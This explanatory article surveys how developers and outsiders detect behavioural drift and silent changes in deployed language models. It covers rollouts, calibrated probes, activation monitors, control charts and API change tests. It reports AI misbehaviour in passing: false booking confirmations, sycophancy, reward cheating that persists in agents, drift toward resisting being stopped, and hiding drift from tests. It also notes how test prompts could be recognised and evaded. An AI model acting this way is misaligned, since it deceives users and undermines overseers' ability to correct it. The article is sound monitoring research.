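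Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 is harder to judge, because Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the duration behind the 2.28% rise in persisting edits and the 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor has enough traffic to measure differences of that size. If half of all edits persisted before, about 30,000 independent edits per version would usually reveal the first change. If 5% of users' messages were dissatisfied follow-ups, the second would take about 300,000 messages per version. But in the published cycle, each new checkpoint goes straight from automated test suites to deployment. Jackson and colleagues don't mention comparing individual checkpoints on live traffic, or what result would stop a rollout.

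### What a short rollout misses

A stop rule that relies on users' reactions can't catch flattery that users like. GPT-4o's flattering update did well in its small A/B test because users liked it, so the 24-to-48-hour rule would have let it through too. OpenAI then began the full rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day, before the two days of monitoring that revealed the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so stopping at 5% would have limited exposure to about 25 million people, probably still enough for the same complaints to surface.

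Harm that users don't notice, such as the simulated assistant's false booking confirmations, doesn't show up in their ratings. A staged rollout can catch these failures only if the developer checks outcomes independently, for instance by comparing what an agent claims to have done with the tool's records.

Other harms take weeks to appear. OpenAI said that it "did not fully account" for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Memory leaks in software are similar, because a program fails only after it has gradually used up the device's memory. Common sequential tests assume that one version's failure rate is a constant multiple of the other's, which isn't true when one version has a leak. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) offers tests without that assumption and applies them to a real canary test.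 These tests handle late effects correctly but can't detect an effect before it happens, so users have to stay on the same version long enough for late effects to appear.

### When the rollout also supplies the training data

When a new checkpoint arrives every five hours, none is in use long enough for a staged rollout to measure its effects over weeks. The developer can instead keep a small random group of users on the trusted checkpoint for a month or more and compare them with users who receive every update. This measures the cumulative effect of the training loop, but it can't show which update caused a problem, and the group misses any improvements.

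A cautious rollout also slows the training. At 5% of traffic, a batch of data that took Cursor's Tab 1.5 to 2 hours to collect could take 30 to 40 hours. The developer could add data from the other 95% of users, but those data come from an older model, so training on them carries the usual risk of overshooting. Composer's users currently react within about an hour of an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours before a user sees the result, so a five-hour cycle would collect little feedback.

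Conversations with the users who test a checkpoint become training data for the next one, so if the testers are volunteers, the model learns from enthusiasts. At least some guardrail metrics have to come from outside the reward, since a metric that shares the reward's bias can't expose it. The developer should keep a checkpoint's data out of training until that checkpoint's rollout stage has ended. Otherwise, the next model may learn from conversations with a version that the developer is about to reject under the stop rule.

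Some evidence suggests that staged rollouts aren't always worth the delay. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) simulated repeated retraining of classifiers on 13 streams of changing data, with a two-stage canary test before each release. When the score penalized each retraining no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams. A likely reason is that the canary delayed good updates, while retraining soon replaced the bad ones. The data also shifted during each comparison.

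Their score weights every error equally and lets later successes offset it. That is reasonable for autocomplete, where a bad suggestion wastes a moment of the user's time. It is a poor fit for a chatbot that gives harmful encouragement to someone in a crisis, since better answers the next day don't undo the harm. A developer of a general assistant could run the fast loop on a small random share of consenting users and release a checkpoint to everyone only every week or two, after full testing and a longer comparison with the trusted checkpoint. Most users would then get improvements later, and the small group would bear the risk of the untested versions.

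## How do developers detect drift in a model they run?

Developers use release gates and rollouts to check one update at a time, but drift can build up over dozens of updates. To detect it, a developer has to keep comparing the live model with the trusted checkpoint. Three things are worth measuring: the model's answers to a fixed set of questions (called probes), how often certain behaviours occur in live traffic, and the model's activations.

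| Measurement | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to fixed probes | Changes in the model, because the questions stay the same | Behaviour that no probe covers, and behaviour that differs between tests and real use |
| Rates in live traffic | Changes in what users receive | Harm that the classifier doesn't recognise, and whether the model or its users changed |
| Activations | Changes that the model's answers may not show | Whether a change is harmful, and changes that leave the measured activations alone |

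Live traffic can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 5% of all others. If relationship conversations grow from 2% to 6% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 5.4% to 6.2% even though the model is the same. The developer can correct for this by measuring the rate within each topic and averaging the rates using a fixed share for each topic. It can also have the trusted checkpoint answer a sample of this week's requests. If a classifier flags the trusted checkpoint's replies more often than before, the requests have changed.

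Users can also start reacting differently to the same output. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) monitored an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They point out that a shift in the records could come from a new model or prompt, or from clinicians who have begun to rely on the drafts too much. Cursor's measure of persisting edits is ambiguous in the same way, because more edits will persist if Composer improves or if programmers stop checking its work.

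### A calibrated set of probes

A model's answers to the same probe questions vary from one run to the next. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calibrates a set of probes the way a laboratory calibrates a scale, by checking that it gives the same reading twice, testing it on known weights and stating the smallest difference it can detect.

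Each question, or stem, is designed to reveal one tendency, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another language model rewrote each stem as six paraphrases, and each paraphrase is one probe. Answers to paraphrases of the same stem tend to agree, so Kaplan's statistics treat the stem as the independent unit. There were three sets of questions:

- **Self-interest** (30 stems, 180 probes): does the model decline options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs?
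- **Oversight** (30 stems, 180 probes): does the model accept being stopped or modified?
- **Harmful requests** (35 single questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark): does the model refuse?

A separate language model judged whether each reply was the intended, or aligned, one. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between two model versions in the percentage of replies judged aligned.

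The null test measures how much apparent drift is only noise. Each version answered every probe twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance.

Kaplan tested whether the probes detect real drift by deliberately causing it. He fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the share of harmful answers differed between versions. He measured drift relative to the version trained entirely on correct advice.

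Kaplan also separated the judge's noise from the model's. When the judge scored the same 600 replies twice, its labels matched 98.5% of the time. Across the comparisons he analysed, the judge accounted for 2–16% of the variability and the models' randomness for most of the rest. Improving precision therefore requires more questions, since a better judge would barely help.

The probes would detect a drift 80% of the time if it were at least 2.8 standard errors, and halving that threshold takes four times as many stems. Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little and a drift of about 3 points was detectable. Qwen with reasoning off and Llama varied more, and their smallest detectable drift was about 6.5 to 11 points. For harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. By the same rule, detecting a one-point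 drift in the easiest case would take about 300 stems.

When Kaplan found no drift, he also reported how large a change his test could have missed. He used the smallest range centered on zero that contained the 90% confidence interval for the difference. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers and tested with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the range was about 2.9 points either way. A developer can then judge whether a change of that size is small enough to ignore.

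A developer should score each tendency separately because a combined score can hide changes in individual ones. In a preliminary run, training on harmful advice lowered the aligned rate across seven dimensions combined by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight, although the oversight result was borderline. Picking the dimensions that moved most tends to exaggerate their effects, so Kaplan wrote new stems for the main study, where the self-interest drop was 12 points.

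### Drift that reasoning hides

Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same weights with this reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in aligned self-interest answers, in points, relative to training on correct advice. The last column shows a power-seeking reading from Qwen's activations, as a percentage of that reading's shift at the full dose.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's power-seeking activations |
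|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the drift grew steadily as the share of harmful data rose, although at 25% it was too small to distinguish from zero. The activations changed at a similar pace.

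A short burst of reasoning hid most of the drift. At the 75% dose, allowing the model at most 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. The model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions, because its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. Neither explanation has been tested, and production RL on a model that reasons before each action might change its reasoning too.

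A change in settings can expose drift that an earlier update caused. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, it tested for intelligence and speed. Kaplan's results suggest that a developer should also rerun its behavioural probes before such a change, and run every test battery with reasoning on and off.

### How far Kaplan's results carry over

Kaplan tested two small open models and induced the drift himself through fine-tuning. He did not test updates from a provider or training on users' reactions. The main study did not test for sycophancy, the most likely result of training on approval. All its questions were in chat format, so it could miss drift in agents. Kaplan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that learned to cheat on its rewards in coding environments. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model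 looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

Two AI judges also rated the probes 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test instead of a real user. Answers to the self-interest stems that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This is reassuring about accidental drift, but it doesn't rule out a model that hides drift on purpose.

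To find out whether users are still safe, a developer should also measure the model's total change from the trusted checkpoint. Comparing it with a version trained on correct advice isolates the effect of harmful content but misses damage from the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the original models. After measuring the total change, the developer can use a matched control, such as the same update without the user signal, to help find the cause.

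In a loop that releases a checkpoint every five hours, the live model and the trusted checkpoint should run on the same server, because readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. The developer also needs a test designed for repeated checks, as at a release gate.

### Reading the activations

Developers can detect a change in a model's activations before anyone finds a prompt that brings it out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a technique that starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. As in training-time steering, the developer takes the difference between the average activations with and without the trait. The developer then tracks how far each checkpoint has moved along that direction.

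Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, combine seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They were looking for emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Their monitor works as follows:

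1. Before fine-tuning, compute each direction from 150 activations under system prompts that encourage the trait and 150 under prompts that discourage it.
2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations.
3. Measure how far that average has moved along each direction, which gives seven numbers.
4. Feed the numbers into a small statistical model, fitted on earlier training runs, that predicts how often the checkpoint gives misaligned answers.
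5. Flag the checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%.

One drift monitor was tested on 468 checkpoints of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained on types of data that weren't used to build the monitor. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor built on a single persona vector for evil missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Training loss, which developers already track, missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

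The monitor raised the alarm before misbehaviour crossed the 6% line in only four of 24 dangerous runs. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. But it takes less computation than full behavioural tests because it needs only the activations for 115 prompts, so a developer can reserve the full tests for the checkpoints it flags.

Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' code on his own models and found the readings less specific. Fine-tuning on harmless, correct advice shifted Qwen's reading for power-seeking, and fine-tuning on harmful answers shifted it only about 1.5 times as far. The two results are compatible, because Kaplan examined each direction separately, whereas Nghiem and colleagues trained a predictor on the pattern across all seven. They also found that overall movement was a poor guide to misalignment. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the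 main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. A single reading can therefore be a reason to look more closely, but it isn't enough to judge whether an update is harmful.

The predictor also has to match the model and training method it monitors. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when applied to full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them without adjustment and 16% after refitting. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and refitting didn't restore reliable detection. This is a serious weakness in a production loop because each update starts from the last. The directions and the starting point should come from the trusted checkpoint, and even then nobody has shown that the method works for RL.

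Activation scans are quicker and cruder. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measures how clearly a model's activations separate matched pairs of prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse. Strong separation suggests the safety training is intact. The scan uses three groups of 16 pairs and takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. In cross-validation on 14 open models, it classified 10 correctly (71%). The confidence intervals for the separation scores had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, while the cutoffs for a pass and a critical failure were 1.5 apart, so a single scan can't reliably classify many models.

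The scan can also compare a model's directions and separation with a stored baseline, which is more useful for a developer who has a trusted checkpoint. Neither version caught DarkIdol, an "uncensored" Llama variant that kept its original activation structure but complied with harmful requests 97% of the time. A model can evidently still distinguish harmful from harmless requests but no longer act on the difference, as Guo and colleagues also found in their fine-tuned models. Probes would catch this easily, so a developer needs both probes and the scan.

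All these methods need access to the model's activations. A company that trains its own model has this access, but a customer using the model through an API doesn't and has to rely on the outside tests described in the next section.

### Watching live traffic

To monitor a live model, developers usually have an automated classifier label a sample of its conversations, then track how often each label appears. The labels can cover harms and behaviors such as refusing or asking a question. Cursor noticed Composer's falling edit rate through similar monitoring.

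An imperfect classifier can still detect a change, but its errors make the change look smaller. If it catches 60% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a true rise of one percentage point appears as 0.59 points. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge scores both versions. That holds as long as the judge itself stays the same and can detect the change.

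A control chart plots a rate over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. The simplest kind looks at each day separately and misses small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart adds up small excesses. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives the one-sided form:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + Z_t − μ₀ − δ).

Z_t is today's rate, μ₀ is the baseline and δ is a small allowance for noise. S stays near zero while the rate is normal and climbs when the rate stays high. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

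Suppose a developer classifies about 12,000 conversations a day, and 5% of them are normally sycophantic. The daily rate then has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. If the true rate rises to 5.2%, a chart with a limit three standard errors above the baseline would take about 44 days on average to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart with δ = 0.1 points and a threshold of one point would take about 10 days. Both would raise a false alarm about once every two or three years. But a developer that updates the model every five hours could release nearly 50 checkpoints in 10 days, so it couldn't tell from the alarm which update caused the rise.

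Zhou and colleagues address a different problem, which is that a developer has to choose in advance which rates to chart. They use the same betting idea as Richter and colleagues' test for release gates, but their monitor keeps revising its guess about what has changed. It starts with a calibration set of normal records (30 were enough in their tests). For each new record, it uses the earlier ones to choose a scoring function f that should give higher scores after the suspected change. It calculates r, the new record's score minus the average score on the calibration set, and updates its evidence M:

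M ← (1 + M)(1 + λr),

where λ is the size of the bet. Adding 1 at every step stakes a fresh gambler, so a long quiet period doesn't leave the monitor too poor to react. The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, and on average at least about 1/α records pass before a false alarm. A developer who scores 10,000 conversations a day and accepts one false alarm a month would set the threshold at 300,000. If the bets gained 2% per conversation after a change, M would grow from zero to that threshold in about 440 conversations.

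Zhou and colleagues compared the clinical notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the AI scribe. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the records, which showed that clinicians were restructuring the drafts and deleting unnecessary content less often. Many of the rheumatologists said that the notes had improved. After an alarm, someone should therefore read the records before anyone treats the change as damage.

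### When the judge changes

A live monitor that uses another company's model as its judge can report drift when only the judge has changed. To check for this, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes that the developer set aside a few hundred items with human scores and have the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge has changed.

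Li tested this with 200 such items and had the judge rescore one of them for every five records in the stream. When Li replaced the judge with a different version of Gemini, the check detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, with median delays of 498 and 555 records. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to handle because it made the product look worse. When the check could override an alarm about the product within a 300-record window, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on the other. In a test with a simulated shift in the judge, the monitor attributed most of the judge's changes to the product when there were only 50 items and the judge rescored one for every 20 records.

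Li also tested rerunning an ordinary test on a rolling window after each new observation, which the paper calls standard industry practice. This raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other, while the betting test raised them on about 3%. Li's monitor of the product shows again why a developer should split the results by topic. When quality fell in only one topic, a single overall score never detected it at any sampling rate Li tried, but separate scores for each topic did.

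### Setting the threshold

An alarm threshold that works for one model or group of users may fail for another. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM charts on models that predict clinical risk, in 48 runs with three random seeds. At one threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The paper recommends no default threshold and instead advises developers to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, set the threshold using stable data from their own users, and recalibrate it when those users change.

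Changing the model can also break a monitor. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned rules for detecting drift within a conversation on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold caught 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 steady conversations. Since a production loop keeps changing the model, the developer has to keep checking that the monitor still works.

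A monitor could update its own baseline instead of keeping a fixed one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn after deployment, and *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* adjusts its threshold to keep the alarm rate at a chosen level. But if the threshold keeps adjusting after a model has drifted, it can rise until the new behaviour no longer triggers an alarm. A baseline that changes only when the developer approves a new trusted checkpoint is safer for slow drift.

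Mathematical guarantees about false alarms also depend on assumptions that live data can break. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested detectors with such guarantees on real forecasting data rather than on language models, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running the complete monitor on clean data and reporting how often it raises an alarm, which is Kaplan's null test applied to the alarm system. In that study, the damage came from the system's automatic response to the alarms. A developer whose monitor hasn't passed such a test could set alarms to pause updates and rerun the probes, so that a false alarm would delay training by only a few hours.

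## How can outsiders tell that a deployed model was silently changed?

People outside the company can't inspect a model's weights or run a trusted checkpoint to compare with the live version. They see only the text that comes back, and usually have only a name to identify the model that produced it. A silent change can break a developer's API-based product overnight and prevent researchers from reproducing earlier results. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators assess a model once and assume that the provider will keep serving it.

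A fixed version name doesn't show that a deployed model is unchanged, because the name usually identifies the weights at most. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a provider can retrain the weights or quantise them, storing them at lower precision to save money. It can also edit the system prompt, the safety classifiers or the documents that the model searches, or route some requests to a different model.

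New hardware or serving software also alters the output, sometimes without the provider noticing, in which case it can't disclose the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks.

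### Same name, different behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) first drew wide attention to the problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. GPT-4 also answered sensitive questions less often, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code. Kaplan notes that the team also measured how often a version changed its answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of only 2.8% and 7.0%.

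One objection is that some of these changes were in format, not ability. If a model wraps its code in extra formatting marks, an automatic test that runs the reply as it stands will fail, even if the program is correct. Similarly, if half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so a fall to 51% may reflect a new habit of answering more than a loss of mathematical skill. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the changes occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. The objection matters when judging whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but a change in format alone can still break software that expects bare code.

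The March and June models were also publicly labeled as different versions, so the study shows how much a model can change between versions. It does not show that a provider changed a model while keeping its name the same.

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to showing that a deployed model had silently changed. They ran their simulated conversations about delusions through OpenAI's API in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August run that used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and feeding a delusion, as good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help. By October the ratio had reversed.

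Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in both runs, so a change in Kimi K2 could have caused the reversal. But GPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates, which makes that explanation unlikely.

The name gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias that the provider can point at a newer version. According to OpenAI's documentation, it points to the GPT-5 version currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's 3 October update on emotional distress may well explain the reversal. If so, the change was an improvement that OpenAI had announced, but anyone relying on the August results would still have been wrong about the model in service.

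API tests may also be a poor guide to how the chat product behaves. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. Outsiders concerned with chat users therefore have to test the chat product too, which is slower because someone has to type or paste each message.

### Comparing whole replies

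A user who sees a strange reply can't tell whether the model has changed or has merely produced an unusual sample. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question about whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten replies to each from the API.
2. Collect as many replies from a reference. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the reference can be a copy that the tester runs. For a closed model, it can be replies saved from the same API earlier.
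3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Add the average count for pairs within the reference set to the average for pairs within the API set, then subtract twice the average for pairs that mix the two sets.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the original one, conclude that the models differ.

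Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two replies from different sources match at 9. Adding the same-source averages for the two sources and subtracting twice the different-source average gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The result would be close to zero if both sources were the same model.

In simulations with five open models, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also detected a model trained for one pass on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This helps outsiders, who don't know what a provider has been training on.

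Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some of these replies differed more from the original model's than a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later got weaker results with the same test. It detected quantised versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On 70-billion-parameter models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantised version. The paper also found differences between services running the same model on different software. It isn't clear why these results differ so much from the earlier ones, but a pass doesn't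 prove that nothing has changed.

The test is more useful for catching crude substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The outputs one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones on math and science tests.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Replies contain only the tokens the model picked, so small changes are hard to see. If an update lowers the chance of a word from 60% to 58%, a tester needs about 9,500 samples from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model gave to the most likely next tokens, which let a tester see the shift directly.

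Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities in a very cheap test:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the top candidates (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat this ten times, then collect another ten replies later.
3. Average each candidate's log probability within each batch. If a candidate is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value in that list.
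4. For each candidate, take the absolute difference between the two averages, then average these differences over all the candidates.
5. Shuffle the replies between the batches to find out how often a difference that large would arise by chance.

Averaging is necessary because an unchanged model returns slightly different values each time, depending on the hardware and the other requests the server is processing. One short prompt is enough because most updates, including fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, alter the whole network.

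To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | AUC | 95% interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
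|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two tests overlap, so the advantage in accuracy is uncertain, but the advantage in cost is more than 2,000-fold. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of sampling an hour, so a batch of ten replies takes ten hours to collect. The log-probability test could detect the deletion of a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing could detect deletion only when about half the weights were gone. All the tests had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, because it changes the model much less than full fine-tuning does.

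The low price allowed Chauvin and colleagues to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. They counted a change only if the average difference in log probability exceeded 1, meaning that a typical candidate token became more or less likely by a factor of about 2.7, so many smaller updates could have passed unnoticed.

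Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the published weights don't change. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, which partly explains the imbalance. But the open-weight endpoints also changed more often, averaging about 1.1 changes per year of monitoring, compared with about 0.3 for the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure.

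A date in a model's name did not guarantee that the model stayed the same. Fireworks, a company that hosts other developers' models, had three suspected changes to a version of DeepSeek V3 whose name includes its release date.

The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes. At the open-weight rate, they would have had about seven, so OpenAI's API seems to have been more stable than the typical host's. But this result covers only changes large enough to cross the threshold, on models for which OpenAI returned log probabilities, and it does not cover ChatGPT.

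### Prompts on the border

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities when asked. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues therefore uses only the first token of the model's reply to border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability.

The test relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Suppose that two tokens are tied for the highest score and an update raises one of their scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. The model used to choose each token half the time and now almost always chooses the same one, so a few requests are enough to detect the change.

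Low temperature has the opposite effect on an ordinary prompt. If one token leads by a clear margin, the model always picks it, before and after a small update. The study shows mathematically that, as temperature approaches zero, the ability to detect a small change grows without limit for tied prompts and falls to zero for all others.

The procedure has two stages:

1. **Finding border inputs.** Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that don't always produce the same first token. For most of the commercial APIs, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Then send five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of replies.
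2. **Checking for changes.** Later, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the mix of first tokens with the record.

Checking five prompts is much safer than checking one. If two tokens are exactly tied, three replies to the same prompt will be identical by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts at once in only about one in 1,000 checks.

On altered versions of nine open models, the border-input test reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only text, a version of Model Equality Testing at zero temperature, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year, about thirty times as much. Border inputs cost more than log probabilities but work with many more APIs.

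In the field trial, the team started with 93 endpoints and monitored 53 on which they had found border inputs, checking each once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the replies stayed different for at least four days. Eight endpoints changed, which is a high rate for such a short period, though the sample favoured cheap services, which may change more often than expensive ones.

Together AI, another hosting company, had publicly recorded one of the eight. In January 2026, it began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model twice the size. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls this silent "though with a public announcement", which is fair because a program that used the old name kept running and received answers from a different model.

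### Keeping a continuous record

A tester has to find border inputs separately for each endpoint, and may need to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that avoids this by sending the same prompts to every endpoint. Each check uses 800 short requests. The software converts the first token of each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning, and measures how far the new vectors are from those of a baseline. It combines the evidence from successive checks using a method suited to repeated testing, like the betting tests that developers can use at a release gate.

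Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on a model they hosted themselves. It flagged each change of model, version, serving software or precision at the next check and raised no false alarms. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

The monitor's results can also vary widely between providers of the same model. In November 2025, it detected no changes in Kimi K2 when the model's developer, Moonshot, served it, but raised an alarm at nearly every check when DeepInfra served it. DeepInfra may have been switching constantly between different machines, in which case the number of alarms measures instability and doesn't show that anyone updated the model.

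After each alarm, Stability Monitor uses the newest measurement as its baseline. This is sensible for finding when changes happened, but a tester who also wants to catch slow drift should keep the first set of replies.

### What an alarm can't show

These tests can show that an endpoint's output has changed, but not why it changed or whether the change matters. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. At another provider, Chutes, the log-probability test flagged a change in the text of the tokens, although their probabilities had stayed the same. The cause was probably a small change in how the software splits text into tokens. A harmful update could produce an alarm that looks the same as either of these.

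Providers rarely help outsiders confirm a change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Among the other field results, the only confirmations are Parasail's reply and Together AI's public record.

Providers can also make the tests harder to run. In September 2025, requests for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, which made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API. Some restrictions have legitimate reasons. Several large providers restricted access to detailed probability data because researchers had used it to recover confidential parts of a model.

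A provider could deceive testers by recognising their test prompts and sending only those to the original model. Prompts from a well-known benchmark are easy to recognise, but border inputs are harder because each tester can find different ones. Cai and colleagues found that changing only a fraction of the replies would also work.

An honest staged rollout causes a similar problem. If a company gives a new version to 5% of users and assigns each user to one version, a tester with one account has a 5% chance of seeing it. With twenty accounts, the chance that at least one sees it is still only 64%.

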